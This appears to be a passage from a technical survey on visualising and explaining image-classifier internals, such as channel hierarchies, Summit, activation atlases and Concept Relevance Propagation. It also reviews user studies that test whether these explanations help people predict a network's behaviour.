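The two columns on the right reproduce the other four exactly. At position 4, for example, one dog group and one car group add up to 2, 1, 1 and 3. Real activations never fit this well. If the snout value at position 2 were 2 instead of 1, no two groups could reproduce the table, and the display would not show that the snout was unusually strong there.

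Contributions to a score merge in the same way. Suppose that at every position the score for "dog" rises by 1 for each unit of ear and by 2 for each unit of snout, falls by 1 for each unit of window, and doesn't depend on wheels. Ears, snouts, wheels and windows then contribute 8, 8, 0 and −9. Merged, ears and snouts contribute 16 and the car group contributes −9, so the total is still 7. But if each unit of wheel raised the score by 3, the wheels' 9 would cancel the windows' −9, and the car group would seem to have no effect.

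In a photograph of a dog and a cat, six groups from a middle layer of InceptionV1 were enough to separate the evidence for the dog from the evidence for the cat. Two groups each raised the "Labrador retriever" score by about 3.75 and slightly lowered the "tiger cat" score. Another lowered the Labrador score by 2.1 and raised the tiger cat score by 0.8.

Six groups would replace the 100,352 activations in VGG-16's conv5_3 with 4,248 numbers and six pictures. A user can factorise the activations to summarise what the network detected, or the contributions to summarise what led to its decision.

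The groups belong to one photograph and one layer, and wouldn't work well for another photograph. To connect layers, the program divides each activation among the groups above in proportion to the size of its effect on them. For example, an activation of 6 with effects of 4 and −2 on two higher groups is split into entries of 4 and 2. The program then factorises the resulting larger table, so that the lower groups fit the higher ones. The researchers weren't confident that this was the best method.

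Merging the channels into six groups in each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers would leave a graph of 78 groups and 432 links, which a person could read in about a day per photograph. The tree would still have 13 billion paths, which would take 109,000 years to read.

### One graph for a whole category

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) merges images instead of channels. It shows one graph for each category, such as "tench" (a fish), with the channels and links that the network uses most often for photographs in that category.

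For every photograph, the program takes each channel's highest value and adds these values across the layer. It then picks the strongest channels until they account for about 3% of the total. If the total is 1,000 and the strongest channels have values of 13, 10 and 7, it picks those three. A channel's importance for the category is the number of photographs for which the program picked it.

The program measures a link by applying the filter to one lower channel at a time and taking the highest value in the result. In the small filter with inputs A and B, A's results were 19, 25, 37 and 43, so its influence is 43, and B's is 77. The program keeps the five most influential lower channels for each higher channel and again counts photographs. In VGG-16, this would keep 20,800 of the 1,634,304 linked pairs for each photograph.

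The links for a whole category still make a very large graph, so the program ranks the channels with Personalized PageRank, which is related to the algorithm that Google developed for web pages. The ranking works like a walker who moves from channel to channel, prefers links that many photographs use, and occasionally jumps to one of the category's important channels. The channels where the walker spends the most time rank highest. The program keeps the top channels in each layer until they hold 7.5% of the layer's total.

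The graph for "tench" surprised Hohman and colleagues. The early layers had no channels for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish and scale channels appeared only in a middle layer. When they checked the training photographs, most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a venomous fish that people don't normally hold, contained no channels for people. This comparison makes it quite plausible that the photographs explain the people channels in the "tench" graph, but Hohman and colleagues didn't cover the hands in the photographs to see whether the score for "tench" fell.

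That test matters because Summit selects channels by how active they are, not by their effect on the score. Five channels appeared in the graphs for many categories even though they responded to irrelevant things, such as the edge of the image. Hohman and colleagues removed them by hand and recalculated all the graphs. They suggest that layer-wise relevance propagation could measure importance better.

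A category graph can also combine features that never appear in the same photograph. If half the photographs of horses showed only heads and the other half only legs, the graph would contain both, and a person might conclude that the network needs both to recognise a horse.

Calculating the graphs for all 1,000 categories took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics cards. If each graph had 50 channels, a person would need 104 working days to look at all the channels.

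### A map of typical activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drop the links and map what a layer typically detects. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all of a layer's channels at one random position in each photograph. A program called UMAP then arranged the million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. To complete the activation atlas, they drew a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and made a feature visualisation of each average.

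In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads blend into fur, then legs, the ground, beaches and water. Each picture shows a combination of channels. Carter and colleagues compare channels to letters and common combinations to words.

The number of pictures in an atlas depends on its grid. A 20 by 20 grid has up to 400 pictures, each averaging about 2,500 activation lists. Atlases of that size for all 13 of VGG-16's layers would have up to 5,200 pictures, more than the network has channels. So an atlas doesn't necessarily save work, although neighbouring pictures are similar and so quicker to look at.

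Averaging can also hide differences between the lists in a cell. For example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which may not resemble anything the network computed. A coarser grid makes this worse. The atlas also can't show combinations of channels that don't appear in the sample. Similar things appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, so a user can't follow "eye" from one layer to the next.

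Unlike Summit's graphs, the atlas led to a systematic experiment. When Carter and colleagues compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", they found a picture on the shark side that looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. Similarly, an air tank on a scuba diver seemed to share features with a steam locomotive.

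The researchers then pasted ten patches, each onto 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five, and about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover part of the original object. This is good evidence that the atlas can reveal real confusions. However, the researchers picked the comparisons that the patches came from, and they note that not every comparison yields such a patch.

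### Concepts made of smaller concepts

None of these displays fully explains how one concept leads to another. Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt in 2017 with the explanatory graph. Its nodes are parts of objects rather than channels, because one channel may respond to both a horse's head and its tail. The program looks for responses that recur in a consistent arrangement across photographs of a category, such as an eye at a certain distance from a nose, and links the parts that occur together in neighbouring layers. It discards responses without a consistent position. The links record which parts appear together and where, so they don't show that one part caused the network to detect another.

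CHAIN (2021) matches units in the network to named visual concepts, then explains a decision in terms of concepts from a high layer, and those in terms of concepts from lower layers. The reader sees words instead of channel numbers, but the method needs a list of concepts in advance.

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds its concepts without such a list. It cuts many photographs of one category into crops and factorises a layer's activations for all the crops together, so the same groups apply to the whole category. It measures each concept's importance by varying how strongly the concepts are present and calculating how much of the resulting variation in the score is due to that concept.

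If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations in a lower layer. A concept that covers a whole dog's head might split into ears and snouts. This repeats the decomposition tree with concepts in place of channels. Starting with three concepts and splitting each into three, down to a fifth level, would again make 363 pictures, so a person saves work only by splitting a few of them. The smaller concepts come from crops that contain the larger one, which shows that they occur together but not that the network uses the smaller ones to detect the larger.

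The *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) adds measured links between concepts. The user chooses some layers and a set of images that represent a task. The program then builds the graph in three steps:

1. For each chosen layer, it repeatedly divides the images into regions, using the layer's own features to decide which areas belong together.
2. It clusters the regions from all the images, separately for each layer. The centre of each cluster is a concept and becomes a node.
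3. It calculates a number for each link, which measures how much a concept in an earlier layer contributes to one in a later layer.

The third step adapts an older method called TCAV, which tests whether a concept matters for a category. TCAV learns the direction in a layer that separates, say, striped images from others. If a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra" in 80 out of 100 photographs, the result is 0.8. The VCC uses the same idea to test whether a concept in one layer matters for a concept in a later layer.

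Eight concepts in each of five layers would make 40 concepts and 264 links, including eight to the category. A person could look through them in about five hours. But a test based on small steps, like other gradient methods, misses effects that pass through a ReLU that is off.

### Relevance through one channel at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the network's own channels and lets the user choose which ones to follow. It works like layer-wise relevance propagation, but blocks all channels in a layer except those the user has selected:

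Rⱼ(θ) = Σₖ (aⱼwₖⱼ / Σₘ aₘwₖₘ) Rₖ(θ), summed only over the channels k in θ

Here θ is the user's selection, and the other symbols are the same as before. In a layer where the user selects nothing, all channels pass on their relevance.

In the earlier example, an eye channel received a relevance of 9 from a face channel and 2 from a skin-texture channel, and the ordinary method passed on the total of 11. If the user selects the face channel, CRP passes on only the 9, and the resulting map shows which pixels mattered to the score through that channel. If the user selects the skin-texture channel, CRP passes on only the 2. The two maps add up to the ordinary one. A user can also select one channel in each of several layers, such as the face channel and then the eye channel, to see a single branch.

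Each selection takes one backward pass, so a user can get any branch of the tree almost immediately. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' method, CRP can follow more than the strongest position in each channel, so it can keep both of a person's eyes. But there are as many ways to select one channel in each layer of VGG-16 as there are paths, so the user still has to choose which to look at or rely on a ranking by relevance.

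Achtibat and colleagues also choose a channel's example images by relevance instead of activation. These examples show what the channel was useful for, which may be narrower than everything that activates it. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, a user can look at only the images in which it supported "cat".

### How the displays compare

The last column of the table shows what connects each display to the network's behaviour.

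| Display | What it explains | Layers | Connection to the network's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis | All training images | One per pooling step, more on request | Case studies with experts |
| Explanatory graph | One category | Several | Parts recur in consistent positions |
| Factorised groups | One photograph | One, tentatively several | Estimated contributions, not tested by removal |
| Summit | One category | Nine | Examples only |
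| Activation atlas | A million images or one category | One at a time | Pasted patches change the answer |
| NeuroCartography | One category | Several | Activating a group shows what it triggers |
| CRAFT | One category | One, or more by recursion | Removing and adding concepts changes the score |
| VCC | A chosen set of images | Any the user selects | Gradient test for each link |
| CRP | One photograph | All | Relevance adds up by construction |

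These connections differ a lot in strength. Relevance scores that add up correctly show only that the program lost no relevance while passing it down through the network. Removing a concept or pasting in a baseball tests a prediction that could have been wrong. A circuit search goes further by running the reduced network. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hohman and colleagues did this for their graphs, so the graphs are better treated as sources of hypotheses.

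Newer work separates the tasks that these displays combined. Archetypal autoencoders find the concepts in a layer, SemanticLens lets people search for channels by concept, and Kwon and colleagues' circuits link the channels behind each concept in a photograph.

Researchers have also applied factorisation to language models. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use a version that allows negative numbers in one of the two tables. They found that the same combinations of neurons recur in features with related meanings, which suggests a hierarchy within a single layer.

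### Whose concepts are they?

A clustering program set to find ten groups will return ten, whether or not the network processes the members of each group similarly. The concepts shown to people may therefore reflect the analyst's choices rather than how the network works.

Factorisation has the same problem even when it fits perfectly. Suppose the photograph in the earlier example had only two positions, with activations (2, 1, 1, 3) and (4, 2, 1, 3). The dog and car groups reproduce both exactly, since the first position is one dog plus one car and the second is two dogs plus one car. But two groups that copy the two positions' activations also reproduce them exactly, and each of those groups mixes dog and car. We can't tell from the activations alone which pair is right. More varied positions, such as one with only a dog, would rule out the mixed groups.

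Researchers also tend to choose what looks sensible. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering methods for their atlas and rejected them because the pictures were harder to interpret. An expert who used CNNVis found a colour detector in a cluster of stripe detectors and dragged it to a cluster of other colour detectors. The new arrangement was easier to read, but it was based on his idea of what belongs together instead of the network's averages.

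Some designers see human involvement as an advantage. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes a display for non-experts, notes that automatic methods can produce image patches people can't understand, and that an earlier system lets people correct and label them. Correcting and labeling the patches makes the concepts easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

Experiments are a better reply. The baseball patch worked on a network that did not use the analyst's map, so the resemblance between baseballs and sharks' mouths was not just the viewer's impression. Replacing a layer's activations with the groups' reconstruction and checking the score would also help, but in the example with two positions both pairs of groups would pass this test. Choosing between them would require changing a single group and seeing whether the network responds as expected from that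 group's label.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the more modest argument that a feature can be useful to think about without being a perfect detector. By that standard, a display's groups can be approximate as long as they don't lead people to false conclusions about the network. A user can guard against some false conclusions by repeating the analysis with six, eight and ten groups and trusting only the groups that keep appearing. Even then, a group could keep appearing because the things in it often occur together in photographs, as hands and tench do.

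## Do people understand the network better with these explanations?

Cheng and colleagues call their reduced tree "human-scale" because of the number of pictures in it, but a small display can still give people a wrong idea of the network. The main text of their January 2022 preprint reports no experiment with users. They argue that a chain of evidence is more convincing than isolated pieces, and they cite a psychological theory that people perceive objects by registering basic features first and then combining them. This makes it plausible that a tree would suit people, but they could find it convincing and still misunderstand the network.

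A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation by what people can predict with it:

Utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

The predictions are about what the network does with inputs the explanation didn't cover. The second term matters because people can often guess a lot from the photograph alone.

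### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on channels inside a network, InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw pictures of what activates a channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the choice as easy as possible. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

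| Pictures shown for each channel | Real photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| The same, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | about 65% |

Without any pictures, people scored close to 50%, so both kinds help a lot. But people were more accurate with the real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, than with the optimised images in every comparison. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Some participants found the optimised images exhausting to understand.

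Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. This is some reassurance that the channels in published figures aren't unusually readable. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and they don't know how the participants did it.

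In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 crowd workers. They tested 767 channels and other units from nine networks, though not VGG-16. With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images, but neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. People did better on InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, than on the most recent designs. In most of the networks, a layer's position was only weakly related to how easy its units were to understand, so someone reading a tree can't count on the top or the bottom being easier.

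A score of 80% is less impressive for a whole branch of the tree. If people know the answer for some channels and guess for the rest, 80% means they know it for 60% of the channels and get half of the other 40% right by luck. They would then understand every channel on a five-channel branch only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. This estimate is crude because recognising a matching photograph is not the same as naming a channel, and the channels on a branch may help to explain each other.

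The task is also easier than reading a real tree, where a channel may matter even when its activation is far below its maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test for two of the networks, taking the stronger photograph from the 99th percentile of the channel's activations instead of the very top and making the weaker one less extreme too. Scores fell sharply. With optimised images, people did little better than guessing.

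A channel's moderate activations may come from a different meaning that the example pictures never showed, which could make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues consider the test fair because they found that the distribution of activations has one smooth hump, without a separate peak at the top. That doesn't quite settle the question, because a channel's responses to cats and to cars could both cover the whole range, but a person with a real tree would face the same problem.

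### Right answers for the wrong reason

People can also choose correctly without understanding the channel, by ruling out the photograph that looks like the examples that activate it least. To measure how much this helps, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakest examples but replaced the strongest with photographs from the middle of the channel's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it.

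| Network | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

So about ten of the 33 points by which ResNet-50's score was above chance don't require knowing what activates the channel. The correction also reverses the ranking of the two networks. It doesn't account for the whole effect, since Borowski and colleagues' participants reached 73% with a single strong example and no weak ones.

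Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Each feature came with an optimised image, nine photographs and heat maps of where it was active in them.

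The score for a click depends on p, the share of pixels with a lower activation than the one clicked, and on m, the same share for a pixel of average activation. Above the average, it is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If an average pixel ranks above 60% of the others and the participant clicks on one that ranks above 90%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The 377 people who passed the quality checks typically scored between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the network, so people can often locate a feature after seeing a few examples of it.

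Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the network. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between people's descriptions. This weakens any study that only asks people whether an explanation makes sense to them.

### Scoring channels without people

Testing explanations on people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing each of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, VGG-16's 4,224 channels would cost about $15,000. That may be affordable once, but not for comparing hundreds of networks or checking a network repeatedly during training.

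Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore let a program do the task. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the examples that activate a unit most and least, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two photographs to choose between. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

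p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples, σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and α is a constant the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

For example, the strong photograph might have a similarity of 0.7 to the strongest examples and 0.3 to the weakest, and the weak photograph 0.4 and 0.5. The square bracket is then 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5, and with an illustrative α of 4, p is 0.88. If the strongest examples are useless and resemble both photographs equally, with a similarity of 0.4, the bracket is still 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2, and p is 0.69. The program can also solve the task by elimination, so its score has the same weakness that Colin and colleagues found.

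The score predicts very well how people do on the original task. Its correlation with human scores was 0.80 for single units, and noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also made predictions in advance, picking the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks, and tested them on 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

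The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The more accurate networks tended to have less readable units, and readability also fell as accuracy rose during training. According to Colin and colleagues, most of the differences between networks come from a minority of very unreadable units, which they link to superposition. Someone who reads only a few branches might rarely come across such units in one network but often in another.

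### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

People can recognise a similar photograph without knowing which part of it activates the channel. A channel for dogs' eyes and a channel for dogs' faces, for instance, would have nearly the same example photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict how a change to a photograph affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

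Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. People who saw no examples of what activates the channel were right 60% of the time. Those who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw other kinds of example were right 66% to 67% of the time. The explanations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, much less than in the easier task. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort or training can't account for much of the weak result.

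Rules that ignore the channel do almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is correct about 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy where the square hides the less varied area.

In one condition, the researchers blurred everything in the example photographs except the patch that mattered most to the channel. This gives information similar to an attribution map's, and it didn't help participants more than the whole photographs did. But the participants never saw a map for the photograph they had to judge, whereas the tree provides one. The result is therefore stronger evidence about catalogues of channels than about the tree.

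This task resembles the most convincing use of the tree, in which Cheng and colleagues covered a dog's ear and the network stopped classifying the image as a cat. The experiment suggests that ordinary users would often cover the wrong part if they had only a channel's example images to go by. They could still learn by trying, because the network's new output would show them their mistake.

### Explanations of a whole decision

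A person can understand every channel in a tree and still not know what the network will do. Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on explanations of a model's final decisions and found that positive results only slightly outnumbered inconclusive and negative ones.

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. These included Grad-CAM and ProtoTree, a network that decides by following a path through a tree of image patches. The explanations made people trust the network's predictions even when they were wrong, and didn't help people reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. So arranging the evidence as a tree doesn't by itself keep people from believing a wrong answer, although ProtoTree's tree branches on yes-or-no questions rather than splitting channels into lower-layer channels.

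Colin, Fel and colleagues tested heat maps on 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Participants studied a classifier's answers alongside the maps, then predicted its answers for new images. The maps helped people notice that a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, but didn't help them predict mistakes on ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's answer but not what the network detected there. If so, a tree with channel pictures should help more, but nobody has shown that it does.

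Studies of circuits have required less of participants. Kwon and colleagues asked people to judge their circuits, but not to predict anything. For *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), 15 people checked labels in the image collection and six checked the researchers' interpretations of parts of the circuits. Such checks can catch a wrong label, but they don't measure what a user learns from the finished circuit.

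### How many pictures are too many?

For a single channel, more pictures can be better. Borowski and colleagues' participants improved from 73% to 91% when they saw nine strong and nine weak photographs instead of one strong one. But those 18 pictures all help explain the same channel, and each further channel in a tree needs its own explanation. Showing many pictures per channel also makes it harder to show many channels. A tree that keeps three channels per step can contain up to 184 different channels, which would require up to 3,312 photographs at 18 each.

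People may also need more than a minute per picture to work out what it means. In a test for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five example images for a feature, named what it responded to, and then estimated its activation in other images. Two features, one for bare branches and one for water, took them 25 minutes on average. At 12.5 minutes each, the tree's 363 pictures would take over nine working days instead of six hours, and the 15 on a single interactive route would take about three hours. People who only had to name the features would be faster, but many channels are harder to name than branches or water.

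Experiments that vary the size of an explanation mostly use models much simpler than a neural network. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules and asked them, among other things, to work out what a model would answer. People took longer to use larger rule sets, and rules that define a new intermediate concept and refer to it elsewhere slowed them most. A channel tree consists almost entirely of such concepts, since an eye, for example, matters only because it supports a face.

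Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested 3,800 people on models that predict apartment prices. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the formula. People who saw a formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's answer. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because there was too much to take in. If this carries over to the tree, it is a problem, because the tree has so far been most useful for finding the cause of a mistake.

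The effect found with price formulas may not carry over completely to trees of pictures. A price formula is the whole model, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can use it correctly. A tree leaves out most of the network, and its reader first has to recognise what each picture shows. That should make a large tree harder to understand than an equally large formula. On the other hand, people can recognise a face faster than they can work out a sum. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but the number of facts people can handle doesn't tell us how many pictures they can handle.

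### An experiment that would settle it

No experiment seems to have varied the depth or breadth of a channel hierarchy and measured what people learn from it. Such an experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Participants could see a photograph, the network's answer and one of the displays below, then predict whether the answer would change if a square covered a marked part of the photograph.

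| Display | Pictures | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | How much people can guess |
| A heat map | 1 | Whether channels are needed at all |
| The top three channels of conv5_3 | 3 | The value of a short list |
| The top 12 channels of conv5_3 | 12 | The value of more breadth |
| The top three, with three conv4_3 channels below each | 12 | The value of a second level |
| The same with a third level | 39 | Whether more depth still helps |
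| A two-level tree from an untrained network | 12 | Whether any plausible pictures would do |

The most important comparison is between the trained network's two 12-picture displays, because they differ in structure but not in size. The idea for the last row comes from *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), which includes an untrained network in a test of whether people can detect what channels represent.

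The experiment would need about 1,400 answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 70%. If each person saw 20 photographs, that would take 70 people per display and 490 in total, or somewhat more because one person's answers resemble each other. Several of the experiments above were larger. Limiting people to three minutes per photograph would keep a session to about an hour and test whether the 39-picture tree helps people who don't have time to study all of it. The full tree of 363 pictures would need a separate test with a few patient participants.

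If people scored the same with both 12-picture displays, a plain list of channels would work as well as a tree, at least for this task. If they scored higher with the two-level tree, researchers would have a reason to look for the depth at which adding levels stops helping.
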